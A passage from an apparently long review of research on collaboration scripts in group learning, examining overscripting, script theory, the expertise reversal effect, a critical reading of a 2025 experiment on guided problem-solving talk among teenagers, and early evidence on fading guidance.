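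Nearly all of this evidence compares groups that had a script with groups that had none. On average, the groups with a script learned more. This cannot show that a more detailed script would have helped them more, just as a trial of a drug against no treatment cannot show that a double dose works better. Radkowitsch and colleagues excluded comparisons between two scripts. They also excluded designs that only give each member different material, the lightest way to apply Dillenbourg and Jermann's principle of splitting up what a group needs to know.

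Vogel and colleagues found no significant difference between loose and detailed scripts, but this isn't evidence that detail is harmless. The scripts came from different studies, with different students, subjects and tests. Sweller and colleagues dismissed much of the evidence for inquiry learning on similar grounds, arguing that an experiment should change only one thing at a time. The comparison also had low statistical power. Vogel and colleagues put the probability of detecting a real difference at about 16 per cent for knowledge and 11 per cent for collaboration skills.

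Radkowitsch and colleagues found indirect evidence both for and against more detailed guidance. They counted how many of three activities (sharing information, negotiating and coordinating) each script prompted. With extreme results excluded, the average effect on collaboration skills was 0.71 for scripts that prompted one activity, 0.67 for two and 0.52 for all three, but the trend was not significant. Among scripts that prompted only negotiation, however, the more structured ones seemed to teach more about the subject.

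Better evidence comes from experiments that gave different scripts to comparable groups. In 2013, Noroozi and colleagues compared four groups of 30 learners. One group had a script for sharing knowledge, another had a script for discussion, a third had both, and the last had neither. By Vogel and colleagues' calculation, the knowledge-sharing script raised subject knowledge by 1.31 standard deviations and the discussion script by 1.10, but learners who had both scripts scored 0.64 standard deviations lower than learners who had neither. Overloaded attention would explain this, though the knowledge scores alone cannot confirm it.

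A 2007 experiment by Stegmann and colleagues provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A script for building single arguments improved subject knowledge by 0.66 and a script for sequences of arguments improved it by 0.71, but the two together improved it by only 0.30. Each condition had only ten groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The combined script's effect on collaboration skills was between those of the other two, so any harm from the extra guidance was to subject knowledge.

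When Vogel and colleagues published their analysis, they knew of no experiment that had directly varied a script's level of detail. Jiao and colleagues describe a later experiment that compared three scripts of increasing detail: one mainly set phases, one assigned activities and one spelled out the mental steps. Students learned the most about argumentation from the second.

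## The view that guidance must match what people already know

On the third view of heavy guidance, whether a script helps or harms depends on what people can already do. Fischer, Kollar and colleagues (2013) worked out this view in most detail in *Toward a Script Theory of Guidance in Computer-Supported Collaborative Learning*. In Vogel, Kollar and colleagues' *Scaffolding argumentation in mathematics with CSCL scripts* (2021), the experiment that favoured the middle of three scripts involved only university freshmen. Schoolchildren might have needed the more detailed script, and mathematicians might have done better with none.

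### What an internal script contains

The theory draws on Roger Schank's later work on memory, which holds that people store knowledge of situations in parts that they can recombine. Vogel and colleagues give the example of someone who learns to ask probing questions while reading with a partner and later asks such questions while solving a problem with a partner. An internal script has four kinds of parts, most with names taken from the theatre.

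A play is knowledge of a kind of joint activity as a whole. Engineers who have a play for investigating failures expect to gather facts, propose causes, test them and settle on one. Each of these phases is a scene, and knowing a scene means knowing which activities belong in it. Engineers testing a cause, for instance, look for facts it cannot explain. A scriptlet is knowledge of how to carry out one such activity. To find a fact that does not fit, an engineer might check whether the suspected cause was already present while the service still worked. A role is a set of expectations about who in the group does what.

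Plays, scenes and scriptlets form a hierarchy, and an external script can target any level. It can set phases (plays), assign activities (scenes) or spell out mental steps (scriptlets). These are the three degrees of detail in Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis.

### How a script can help or get in the way

The effect of a prompt depends on what people already know. If engineers know how to test a cause but haven't thought of doing so, a prompt can trigger that knowledge. If they don't know how, the prompt substitutes for the knowledge they lack. This is the theory's principle of external guidance, that a script lets people take part in joint work at a level beyond their own internal scripts. But if engineers would have tested the cause anyway, as part of a longer plan, a compulsory prompt can interrupt the plan and replace it with a smaller step.

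Another principle is that the more an activity requires transactive talk, in which people apply their knowledge to what a partner has said, the better they learn that knowledge. Even a script at the right level may therefore teach little if each person fills in the prompts alone.

According to the theory, the best level for a script is the highest one at which people already know what they need on the levels below. For example, people who cannot yet rebut an explanation need help with rebutting, while those who can rebut but never organise a proper discussion need phases or roles, and sentence openings would not help them.

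On this theory, overscripting is guidance aimed below the best level, so that it blocks higher-level knowledge people could have applied. The definition concerns the level of the guidance, not its amount. A single compulsory prompt can overscript people if it displaces a better question that one of them was about to ask. A long document that helps experienced staff plan an unfamiliar kind of investigation doesn't necessarily overscript them. Long instructions can also underscript a group, for example by describing phases and roles to people who don't know what to do in them.

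### The payment team as novices and as experts

Suppose the three people investigating the payment failure are all in their first month at work. They can report facts but have never tested an explanation against a timeline. The one-sentence instruction to question each other's explanations and the macro-script's instruction to look for facts that do not fit both require a skill they lack. When the developer suggests that the release caused the failure, the operations engineer may not realise that a trouble-free morning counts against that explanation.

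The form would suit them better, especially with a more specific prompt: "Was the suspected cause ever present while payments still worked?" To answer, they would have to notice that the release had been live all morning, and they might then look for something else that changed at two o'clock. After several investigations, they might ask the question without a prompt.

Suppose three people who have investigated dozens of failures together use the original form. Normally the operations engineer would ask why the release had caused no trouble all morning, and keep asking until somebody mentioned the number of customers. The support agent would then bring up the discount email. But the form has only one blank for a fact that doesn't fit the explanation. The engineer writes "no errors before 14:00", the support agent completes the next line, and the developer changes the explanation to "the release,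 after a delay". All three have followed the form correctly, but nobody has pursued the discrepancy. A reminder to explain the whole timeline would not have interrupted the engineer's questions.

People who have experience with failures may still have no experience of working together. Three senior people who have never met may know how to test a possible cause but not know that the support desk has relevant facts. A rule about sharing facts might help them, even though steps for testing causes would get in their way.

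### Prompts that lowered learning

*Epistemic Cooperation Scripts in Online Learning Environments* (Mäkitalo, Weinberger and colleagues, 2005) describes one of the clearest cases of a script that reduced learning. Forty-eight first-semester education students worked in sixteen groups of three. They spent fifteen minutes reading about attribution theory, which deals with how people explain success and failure, and then had eighty minutes to apply it to three cases on online discussion boards. In one case, a pupil called Michael decides that mathematics is not for him. His parents joke that nobody in the family was any good at it, and his teacher thinks he is making excuses for being lazy.

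Half the groups had a script that put prompts in the window where they wrote their messages. The students had to say, for example, whether Michael's explanation followed a success or a failure, and whether the cause was internal or external, and stable or variable. The prompts gave students steps to follow but no instruction to respond to each other.

Afterwards, each student had ten minutes to analyse a new case alone, without the text, about a student who had failed a course and blamed a lack of talent, although half the class had failed too. Groups that had worked without the script scored 10.75 on average and scripted groups 5.00, a statistically significant difference. The scripted groups had written about 40 per cent more, though Mäkitalo and colleagues do not say whether their word count excluded the prompts. They had also asked each other for information less than half as often, but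 this difference was not statistically significant.

Extracts from two groups show what the missing questions might have contributed. In the unscripted group, one student doubted that Michael's explanation counted as internal and stable. Another explained that talent is an internal cause and unlikely to change, and the first then suggested that training might alter how Michael saw his results. In the scripted group, a student asked whether the real issue was laziness, which can change, but the person she asked did not reply. That person had entered four question marks when prompted for information the theory could not explain. Mäkitalo and colleagues chose these groups because they fitted the overall results, so the extracts illustrate those results but are not further evidence for them.

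Mäkitalo and colleagues suggested that the script had removed some useful uncertainty, and that its closed questions did little to make students elaborate. Vogel and colleagues point to the lack of transactive prompts. Another explanation, from script theory, is that the students already knew how to discuss a case and the prompts replaced this knowledge with smaller steps. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, because nobody measured beforehand how well the students could discuss a case. The students took a test of prior knowledge, but the researchers used it only to check that random assignment had produced comparable groups.

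The students were not experts in attribution theory, so if only knowledge of the subject mattered, detailed help should have benefited them. The result is also less secure than it looks from the difference in scores. Each condition had only eight groups, and the unscripted groups' scores varied three times as much as the others', so a few very good groups may account for much of the gap.

The kind of guidance may also matter more than its level. In *Epistemic and Social Scripts in Computer-Supported Collaborative Learning*, Weinberger, Ertl and colleagues (2005) reported two experiments with 182 students, including Mäkitalo and colleagues' test results. Scripts for how students should interact improved individual learning, while scripts that gave steps for the task did not have the expected benefit.

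### When help for beginners harms experts

Experiments that give the same guidance to people with different amounts of knowledge test the matching view more directly. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Mende and colleagues used scripts to help learners understand texts in depth. Learners with little prior knowledge gained more from a script with a lot of guidance, while those with more prior knowledge gained more from one with little, so neither script was better for both groups. In another study in the review, assigning roles led to fewer errors on difficult tasks but more errors on easy ones. The matching view can explain that result if people can already organise easy tasks for themselves.

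Cognitive load researchers call this kind of crossover the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that strong support reduces the load on beginners' working memory but may stop helping people who know more, or even harm them. The usual explanation is that experts have to process information they don't need. Kollar, Ufer and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of collaboration scripts and heuristic worked examples*, cite a 2011 experiment in which Rey and Buchwald taught people a mathematical optimisation algorithm. Beginners learned more from text with animations, while people with more knowledge learned more from the text alone.

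The latest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff and colleagues in 2025, covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (*d* = 0.505), while those with a lot did worse with it (−0.428). If scores follow a normal curve, the average beginner with strong support would outscore about 69 per cent of beginners with weak support, and the average knowledgeable learner with weak support would outscore about 67 per cent of knowledgeable learners with strong support. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies were in primary schools.

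Both effects are larger than the average gain in subject knowledge from collaboration scripts, and they go in opposite directions. A small average gain could therefore hide sizeable benefits for beginners and losses for experienced people. However, the meta-analysis covers instructional support in general and sorts learners by their knowledge of the subject, while script theory is about their knowledge of how to work together, which may be quite different.

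The two theories also differ on why guidance harms experts. If the cause is redundant information, experts should lose time and attention even on prompts they read and then ignore. If the cause is that prompts block a better plan, the harm should occur only when experts follow them, and a very short prompt could do as much harm as a long one.

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop tutoring software, named a more general version of the problem the assistance dilemma. Help saves learners time and prevents errors, but it takes away the chance to work something out, and withholding it risks wasted effort. They reviewed experiments with their own tutoring programs and concluded that the right balance was still an open problem. They wanted researchers to specify the conditions under which a tutor should give or withhold help. The advice to match help to the learner does not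 solve the dilemma until somebody can determine how much help a particular learner needs.

### A script that helped stronger students more

Kollar, Ufer and colleagues' own experiment found a pattern closer to the reverse of expertise reversal. In a preparatory course for future mathematics teachers, pairs of students spent three 45-minute sessions on problems such as finding and proving a rule about the sum of five consecutive numbers. Some pairs worked with a script that prompted them to go through an argument, a counter-argument and a consensus. The others had been told the same things in a video but got no such prompts while they worked.

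Afterwards the students described how a good discussion should proceed. Scripted students did better on average. Those with average or better school grades gained more with the script than without it, but there was no consistent difference for those with weaker grades. Education researchers call this a Matthew effect, after the biblical verse in which those who have much receive more. Students who already know a lot may find it easier to pick out what matters in written instructions and connect it to their existing knowledge.

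The evidence for this pattern is weak. Chance alone would produce an interaction that large about 6 per cent of the time, and the analysis covered 101 students after the researchers excluded 61 who had missed a session. Grades are also a crude guide to whether someone can hold a good discussion. They correlated only weakly (0.27) with scores on a discussion test that students took before the sessions.

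Results on the discussion test were different for the experiment's other scaffold, worked examples in which a fictional student proves a theorem. Students learned about equally well from the examples whatever their grades, but those with weak grades fell behind when they had to solve the problems themselves. Neither scaffold improved the average student's ability to construct mathematical arguments.

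### A theory that can explain every result

Script theory can also account for the Matthew effect. Students with weak grades may have lacked the scriptlets for building a counter-argument, so a prompt that only told them to produce one was aimed too high. Under the theory, a script that makes experts do worse was aimed too low, and a script that helps was at the right level. Unless researchers measure internal scripts beforehand, they can explain any result this way after the fact.

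The theory also risks circular reasoning. As Radkowitsch and colleagues describe it, the theory treats a group's failure to collaborate well as a sign that its members lack suitable internal scripts. The missing scripts then explain the same failure from which researchers inferred them. Vogel and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the theory, called for studies that measure learners' internal scripts.

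Vogel, Kollar and colleagues (2016), in *Fostering university freshmen’s mathematical argumentation skills with collaboration scripts*, found that a highly structured script taught these skills better than a loosely structured one. In the 2021 experiment, also on mathematical argument with freshmen, the middle level of structure was best. The findings may be compatible, since the researchers report different outcomes and may have defined the levels differently. But a theory that specified the best level in advance would have supplied a predicted answer to the question in the 2021 paper's subtitle, "Which is the optimal scripting level for university freshmen?"

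A proper test would first measure what people can do without a script. Researchers would then predict the best script level for each person, randomly assign scripts of different levels, and check whether the predictions held. The theory would be weakened if one level proved best for everybody, or if people who could already run a good discussion learned most from sentence openings.

Kollar, Ufer and colleagues came close to such a test. Before the sessions in pairs, they asked students to list the phases of a good discussion, to measure their internal scripts. But they used the answers to adjust the final scores, and checked whether the script's effect differed by school grades rather than by these answers. Internal scripts are also hard to measure. When students repeated the listing task after the sessions, their scores correlated only weakly (0.22) with how often they criticised or built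 on a partner's ideas in a joint task without a script. Watching people discuss a comparable problem would probably be a better measure than asking them to describe a good discussion.

Researchers would also have to record what people did with the script. *Appropriation from a Script Theory of Guidance Perspective* (Stegmann, Kollar and colleagues, 2016), a reply to a critique by Pierre Tchounikine, distinguishes how learners perceive a script, how they interpret it and how they put it into practice. Two teams with the same skills may get the same form and use it differently, one as a checklist after a free discussion and the other as a substitute for discussion. If only the second team does badly, the form's level of guidance cannot fully explain the result.

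### What a group with mixed expertise should get

Internal scripts belong to individuals, but a teacher or manager usually gives one external script to the whole group. Suppose the operations engineer in the payment case has fifteen years' experience and the other two started last month. The form would help the newcomers test a cause but would interrupt the engineer, and a script written for the average member might suit none of the three. Without the form, the engineer might solve the problem alone and the newcomers would learn little.

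The experiments on matching are of little help here. Kollar, Ufer and colleagues paired students with similar grades because unequal pairs would have made the results harder to interpret.

Researchers have more evidence about groups whose members have different kinds of expertise. Kollar, Ufer and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Nikol Rummel and Hans Spada in which pairs could solve a case only by combining two fields of expertise. Some pairs followed a script that specified when to work alone and when to share and discuss ideas. They produced better solutions and learned more about collaboration than pairs without a script. Rummel and colleagues later tested similar scripts with physicians and psychotherapists planning a patient's treatment, and again found gains in collaboration skills. The payment team needs the same kind of coordination because each member knows a fact that the others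 don't.

When members differ in skill, it makes more sense to give everyone the same phases and offer detailed prompts only to those who need them. The newcomers could use prompts to propose and test causes, while the engineer answered their questions and stepped in if a test was faulty. The engineer might learn too, since Mäkitalo and colleagues cite research in which learners who gave their partners fuller explanations achieved more themselves. This arrangement follows from the theory, but it would need testing against a single script for everyone.

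Someone also has to decide who gets the prompts. People who choose for themselves keep control of their work but have to judge their own needs. Jiao and colleagues report that adjustable scripts were more useful to learners who were good at regulating their own learning, and in the 2016 experiment participants learned less from an adjustable script than from a highly structured one. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability*, a meta-analysis of 217 studies of simulation-based learning in higher education, found that scaffolding worked better when the computer adjusted it than when learners did. In a group, though, a computer may misjudge who needs help, because newcomers who enter a correct explanation of the payment failure may have worked it out themselves or copied what the engineer said.

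## Whether following steps replaces solving the problem

A test taken after a session can show that a script did harm, as in the experiment on attribution theory, but not that following the steps replaced thinking. To find that out, researchers have to record what people say while they work and separate talk about the problem from talk about the instructions. The most direct attempt so far is an experiment by Wong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffolding Reshapes Dialogic Engagement in Collaborative Problem Solving*, who concluded that detailed guidance had led to overscripting. Their data clearly show that the guidance led to a lot of talk about the instructions, but provide much weaker evidence that this talk replaced anything.

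### Two amounts of guidance

The 78 students, aged 14 to 16, came from one public school and worked in 26 groups of three. Wong and colleagues drew each group from a single mathematics class and used a pre-test to check that the groups were about equally able. They randomly assigned 13 groups to minimal guidance and 13 to maximal guidance. Every group had 50 minutes for the same problem, which required Pythagoras' theorem and quadratic equations. Wong, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe what appear to be the same students in *Rethinking the Potential of Multimodality in Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis*, and add that the students worked by video call without help from a teacher.

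Both versions had four phases, based on the mathematician George Pólya's account of problem solving. Students identified the problem, thought of ideas and made a plan, carried out the plan, then checked the solution and reflected on it. They could enter a phase only after working on the instructions for the previous one. In each phase they got hints phrased as questions, wrote down their own contributions, discussed them and summarized the discussion. The minimal version contained only these elements.

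The maximal version added principles and ready-written prompts to each phase to guide students in using particular problem-solving skills. It also listed dialogue acts, or types of contribution to a discussion. During group activities, each student had to choose one and use it to respond to the group or one of its members.

The minimal version was already a macro-script with enforced phases, so the experiment tested the effect of adding detail to such a script, which most of the pooled experiments did not test. But the maximal version added both problem-solving steps and rules for talking, so we can't tell which caused any difference between the groups.

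### Sorting the talk

The researchers transcribed the conversations and gave each utterance a code for what the speaker was doing. Forty-two codes cover problem solving, such as asking a question to clarify an idea, proposing a method or looking for errors. Five cover script talk, in which students discuss what an instruction means, prompt others to respond to it, respond to it, discuss the group's progress through the script, or lose track of that progress. Three more cover technical and logistical matters, socialising, and calling the group back to work. Two people independently coded 17.5 per cent of the utterances and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

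The students' vocabulary suggests that the distinction between the two kinds of talk is real. Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, trained a language model to recognise the codes and examined which words it relied on. "Radius", "diagram" and "wheelbase", which appeared in the mathematics question but not in the script, pointed to talk about the problem. Talk that used the script was marked by "researcher", "contribute" and "support", which appeared in the script but not in the question. But they found no distinctive words that made sense for talk about progress through the script.

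That kind of talk is also hard to classify in principle. The scheme counts discussing progress on the script as script talk, but discussing progress on the group's sub-tasks as problem solving. When the script sets the sub-tasks, the two are nearly the same. Responses to prompts are similarly hard to classify, because a good prompt asks for an idea about the problem. Coders could give an utterance more than one code, which would solve this if they did so whenever a response contained such an idea.

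These two doubtful codes account for about three-quarters of the script talk. Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova's *Exploring Human-AI Complementarity in CPS Diagnosis Using Unimodal and Multimodal BERT Models* (2025) reports 2,449 script utterances across both conditions combined. Students responded to the script in 976 of these and discussed their progress through it in 846. They discussed what the instructions meant in 533, the only one of the three kinds that is plainly attention spent on the instructions.

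Talk about progress may even be a good sign. *Bridging Talk and Thought* (Kan and Chen, 2026) found across nine sets of conversations that metacognitive regulation, in which people monitor and steer their own thinking, was a key indicator of successful collaboration. *Beyond “That’s a Good Idea”* (2026), from the research institute EngageAI, similarly reports that planning, monitoring and coordinating together were among the behaviours most closely connected with what groups learned. Both results concern regulation in general, though, and asking whether a plan is working probably helps a group more than asking which step comes next.

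### More talk, in more phases

The maximal groups produced 4,821 coded utterances and the minimal groups 2,433. Wong and colleagues also calculated two figures for each student. Quantity is the student's share of all the talk. Diversity measures how evenly the student's talk was spread over the four phases:

*D* = −(Σ *p* log₂ *p*) ÷ log₂ 4

*p* is the proportion of the student's utterances in a given phase, and the sum runs over all four phases. A student who talked equally in every phase scores 1, one who talked equally in only two phases scores 0.5, and one who talked in a single phase scores 0.

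Students with maximal guidance scored higher on both measures, with rank-biserial correlations of 0.459 for quantity and 0.571 for diversity. If every student with maximal guidance were paired with every student with minimal guidance, the one with maximal guidance would have talked more in about 73 per cent of the pairs and more evenly in about 79 per cent. The published statistics imply that this comparison included only 31 of the 39 students assigned to each condition.

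Both differences were statistically significant, but the test assumed that students were independent of one another. They worked in groups of three, where one talkative student can draw the others out or silence them. Cress (2007), in *The need for considering multilevel analysis in CSCL research*, warned that most standard methods cannot analyse such data adequately. With only 13 groups in each condition, the evidence is less certain than the reported *p*-values of 0.002 and 0.0001 suggest.

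More talk does not necessarily mean more thinking. The maximal version told students to make particular kinds of contribution, so some of the extra talk was just students following instructions. The difference in diversity also depends heavily on who was still talking towards the end, because a student who said nothing after the second phase could score no more than 0.5 for diversity. Between the first phase and the last, the number of students with coded talk fell from 29 to 21 in the maximal groups and from 28 to 8 in the minimal groups.

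### The maximal groups' script talk

To find out which behaviours were typical of which phase, the researchers built a network for each condition, linking each code to each phase. Each link's strength was the number of utterances with that code in that phase. Some links would arise by chance, so they kept only those stronger than 95 per cent of the links expected if the same number of utterances were scattered at random.

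In the maximal groups' network, script talk had links to all four phases. Problem solving had links to the first phase for asking questions, answering them, rephrasing ideas, picking out relevant information and proposing methods. Its only later link was to the last phase, for answering questions.

In a second analysis, the researchers listed each student's codes in order for each phase, counting a run of the same code once. They then used an algorithm to find sequences of two or more codes that many students shared. In the maximal groups, none of the frequent sequences in the first three phases contained a problem-solving code. Students moved mostly from one kind of script talk to another, such as from discussing an instruction to responding to it. In the third phase, when they were supposed to carry out their plan, about 64 per cent of the sequences led from script talk to socialising.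 Wong and colleagues took this as evidence that overscripting had made students lose motivation, one of the harms Dillenbourg had predicted.

### The minimal groups' difficulties

Students with less guidance did not use the time they saved to work on solving the problem. In the first phase, the minimal groups made 244 social utterances and 36 about what the problem meant in general terms. Those 244 utterances were a tenth of everything they said in the session. The maximal groups socialised almost as much in that phase (214 utterances), but this was less than a twentieth of their talk.

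The minimal groups also had more trouble staying on task. In the first phase, ten of their 29 frequent sequences began with technical matters or socialising. All ten led back to script talk, but five went through another technical matter first. In the second phase, six of their seven frequent sequences led to socialising, while the maximal groups had no frequent sequences with off-task talk.

In the minimal groups, the network linked proposing a method with each of the first three phases. Wong and colleagues thought these students were stuck and that more guidance might have helped them move on. That explanation is less convincing for the second phase, which was meant for ideas and planning. Elsewhere, they give a link between proposing methods and this phase as an example of what theory would predict. Still proposing methods in the third phase is better evidence of being stuck, although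 a group whose first method had failed would need to propose another.

The minimal groups' most promising sequences of talk also came in the third phase. Some students went from asking a question to addressing a difficulty, or from proposing a method to discussing progress on a sub-task. These sequences stand out because problem-solving talk rarely led to more problem-solving talk in either condition. But only 13 students in the minimal groups had coded talk in this phase, and each sequence came from four or five of them, who could all have been in just two groups.

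The eight students with coded talk in the last phase had no frequent problem-solving sequences, and the network showed no link between that phase and problem solving. The other students either did not reach the phase within 50 minutes or went through it without coded talk. The phase was mainly meant for checking the solution and reflecting on it, but neither condition had a link for either activity, even with the extra prompts the maximal groups received.

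The falling numbers also weaken comparisons between the conditions. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but the few students in the minimal condition who were still talking at the end may have been unusually able or keen.

### What the missing links could hide

A behaviour could occur without appearing as a link, and the threshold for a link was higher in the maximal groups because they talked more. The researchers report using 24 codes, which makes 96 possible links with the four phases. By chance, each link would have about 50 utterances in the maximal groups and 25 in the minimal groups. A link therefore needed more than roughly 62 utterances to appear in the maximal network, but only about 35 in the minimal one.

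In the minimal groups, the link for making sense of the problem was based on 36 utterances and only just passed the threshold. The maximal groups could have made 60 such utterances and still had no link. Wong and colleagues suggested that students in the maximal groups relied on the instructions instead of working out together what the problem meant, but the missing link cannot support this.

The threshold was also the same for every phase, so a phase with less talk was likely to have fewer links. *Heterogeneous Interaction Network Analysis (HINA)* (Feng, Gasevic and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full, including a version that would adjust for how much talk each phase contained. Wong, Wu and colleagues used the default version, which does not. Script talk was also divided among five codes and problem solving among at least sixteen, so the same amount of talk produces stronger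 links when it is about the script. Across both conditions, Wong, Wu and colleagues counted 2,109 problem-solving utterances and 2,449 script utterances, a much more even split than appears in the maximal network.

The five problem-solving links in the maximal groups' first phase must each represent more than about 62 utterances, so these students made at least 300 problem-solving utterances before they reached the planning phase. Since they talked twice as much as the minimal groups, problem solving could have fallen from half of the conversation to a quarter without the number of problem-solving utterances dropping. A smaller share of the talk is therefore not enough to show that script talk displaced problem solving.

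The search for frequent sequences has a similar weakness. The researchers set the cut-off separately for each phase so that at least one three-code sequence would appear, and the published sequences imply very different cut-offs for the two conditions. For each phase, the table gives the number of students with coded talk and the share of them who followed the least common published sequence.

| Phase | Maximal: students | Maximal: lowest share | Minimal: students | Minimal: lowest share |
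|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the problem | 29 | 69% | 28 | 29% |
| 2. Find ideas and plan | 26 | 73% | 21 | 57% |
| 3. Carry out the plan | 25 | 52% | 13 | 31% |
| 4. Check and reflect | 21 | 62% | 8 | 50% |

In the first phase, a sequence shared by eight students in the minimal groups was common enough to appear in the results. More than half of the students in the maximal groups could probably have followed the same sequence without it appearing. None of the minimal groups' sequences in the first three phases was common enough to meet the maximal groups' apparent cut-off. The cut-offs alone could therefore explain why the results show problem-solving sequences for the minimal groups but not for the maximal groups.

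In the maximal groups, at least 20 of the 29 students followed each of the published sequences in the first phase, so the detailed guidance seems to have made their conversations alike.

### Replaced, or finished early?

Wong and colleagues explain the missing late links without displacement. They think the maximal groups decided what to do during the first phase, when they were only supposed to identify the problem, and then used that decision to work through the rest of the script. Similarly, a team in the payment case might find the cause while filling in the first line of the form and spend the rest of the meeting on the other seven. Those seven lines would waste time, but the team would already have done its reasoning. The coded talk fits this explanation at least as well as it fits displacement.

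The argument about motivation is weaker. Wong and colleagues attributed socialising to too much guidance when it followed script talk in the maximal groups, but to too little support in the minimal groups. The minimal groups' frequent sequences led to socialising a phase earlier than the maximal groups' did, and in the last phase at least half of the sequences in both conditions led to it. The sequences also allow other talk between their steps, so a student who answered a prompt early in the phase and joked near the end would count as having moved from script talk to socialising.

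The recordings contained more direct evidence about motivation. Wong, Wu and colleagues also coded emotions, counting 920 negative utterances and only 39 positive ones across both conditions. Many of the negative utterances expressed only bewilderment, but 308 were complaints that the work was difficult or that the student disliked it. If the maximal groups made far more of these complaints, even allowing for how much they talked, the case for lost motivation would be much stronger, but the comparison of the two conditions leaves out the emotion codes.

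The students were also new to the maximal guidance and, according to Wong and colleagues, put a lot of effort into working with it. If the attention explanation is right, practice would have reduced the script talk, but a single 50-minute session is too short to test that.

The paper's largest gap is that it reports no scores for the groups' solutions and no test of what students could do afterwards. Wong and colleagues leave the connection with learning to future research. Scores would have helped to show whether the maximal groups had solved the problem early. Students had already taken a pre-test with a similar problem, so another version after the session would have been a simple unaided test. Without one, it is unclear whether the maximal groups learned less than the minimal groups, the same amount or more. The small average gain in the pooled experiments is a reason not to assume that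 the script talk reduced learning.

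## Whether withdrawing guidance restores independent reasoning

The usual remedy for overscripting is fading, in which a teacher or a program removes the script bit by bit and the group is expected to resume reasoning for itself. This is plausible for the experienced version of the payment team, who could test a cause before anyone gave them a form. Newcomers who have only tested causes by filling in blanks may have no earlier way of reasoning to return to. Most experiments on fading set out to teach students a strategy, so they are better evidence on whether fading helps people acquire a way of reasoning than on whether it restores one that a script displaced.

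### Deciding when help should end

Help can end on a fixed schedule, when measurements show that people no longer need it, or when people choose to do without it.

A fixed schedule for the payment team might be to remove two lines of the form after every third investigation. *Computer-Based Scaffolding Strategy* gives the example of high-school students who first got sentence openings inside a text box, later a simple prompt, and finally nothing. Such a schedule only requires tracking time or counting uses, but the designer has to know in advance how long people usually take to learn. *Fading distributed scaffolds*, which describes science journals whose later prompts are less structured, acknowledges that this is hard to judge, especially for printed materials that cannot be changed once students have them.

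Under a performance rule, the software might hide a prompt once the team has done that step well in two investigations, and restore it if the team then skips the step. One program had four levels of help: none, a hint, an example and the answer. Students started with hints, then moved down to no help after a correct answer or up to an example after a wrong one. This works when answers are right or wrong, but it is much harder to measure how well three people have tested an explanation. Designers may therefore settle for evidence that a step took place. In *Analytics of self-regulated learning scaffolding*, the software hid a suggestion, such as checking an essay against the marking rubric, once its records showed that the student had followed it.

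Another difficulty with performance rules is that people who do a step well with a prompt on the screen might not do it without one, so the software has to withhold the prompt occasionally as a test.

The third rule is "hide any line you no longer need". The software measures nothing, so learners have to judge their own ability, which they often do badly. Many tutoring programs do the opposite and let students ask for more help. Their hints usually get more detailed with each request, and some students keep clicking until they get the answer.

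### Why fading should work, and why it might not be enough

Wecker and Fischer (2011), in *From guided to self-regulated performance of domain-general skills*, explain fading using a theory of how people acquire skills. They taught students to challenge the relevance of an argument in six steps: find the claim, find the argument for it, identify the type of claim, identify the type of argument, check whether the argument supports the claim, and write a counterargument.

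In one of their examples, someone recommends training to change how a pupil called Lisa explains her failures, because her present explanations will harm her motivation. The predicted harm is relevant to this recommendation only if the training would help. Nobody has shown that it would, so the counterargument can start there.

A student following a script reads the prompt for each step and carries it out. After enough repetitions, the student may form a rule of their own, such as "once I have the claim and the argument, I look at what type of claim it is". Using the rule without a prompt strengthens it. A student who can always read the prompt may never need to rely on the rule, so fading the prompts seems necessary.

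Wecker and Fischer doubted that withdrawing guidance was sufficient. Once a prompt disappears, the student has to decide on the next step, carry it out and notice any mistakes, but has only practised carrying steps out. They proposed that a partner could take over the checking for a while.

### Partners who checked each other's steps

Their experiment involved 126 education students in 63 pairs. As in Mäkitalo and colleagues' experiment, the students used attribution theory to discuss a pupil struggling with mathematics. They wrote critical replies to six analyses of the case, which the researchers posted under the names of two invented group members. Every pair began with a script that highlighted the current step, listed types of claim and argument, and explained the terms.

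For some pairs, the script stayed the same. For the others, the software removed the explanations after the second reply, then replaced the prompts, in random order, with "Please perform this step on your own". In the last ten minutes, these students had only an empty text box. Some pairs in each condition also had peer monitoring, in which one partner ticked boxes to show which steps the other had done properly, and the student who had written the reply then revised it. Wecker and Fischer analysed one student from each pair, never the one who had done the checking.

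Afterwards, students described how they would check and counter an argument. They got one point for each of the six steps and one for the right order. Students who had both fading and a partner's checks averaged 4.24, while those in the other three conditions together averaged 1.35, a gap of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. The average in those three conditions was low even though many of the students had followed the steps with the full script in front of them throughout.

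Practice without prompts seems to have helped students learn the two harder steps of the five that Wecker and Fischer examined. Among students whose script faded, those who could describe how to identify the type of argument had done that step more often than the others after its prompt disappeared, but no more often before. The same was true of checking whether an argument was relevant. Wecker and Fischer found no such difference for the three easier steps.

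Students without a partner's checks did fewer of the steps once the prompts had gone. But students who kept the full script also did fewer steps over time, and fading did not make the decline significantly steeper. Forgetting does not explain the decline among students who still had the instructions on the screen. Wecker and Fischer suggest that the script may have left students feeling that they had too little control, which is one of the harms critics of scripting predict. A partner who reads every reply might counteract this by making effort visible.

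It is less clear that the partner's checks preserved independent work. Wecker and Fischer argue that the checks did more than remind students of the steps, because reminders would also have helped students with the full script. But those students could already see the steps, so they would have learned nothing new from reminders. For students with a faded script, the feedback may have restored the missing prompts after each reply. They would then have lost help more gradually, which could still be a good way to learn.

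The condition that worked included only 17 students. The final test measured whether they could describe the strategy, not whether they could use it to write a better counterargument. The study had no pre-test or later follow-up.

### Fading over several weeks

A single session may be too short for people to internalise a script. In a 2007 experiment by Kollar, Fischer and Slotta, students worked for only two hours. They argued better while they had a script but went back to their old habits as soon as the researchers switched it off.

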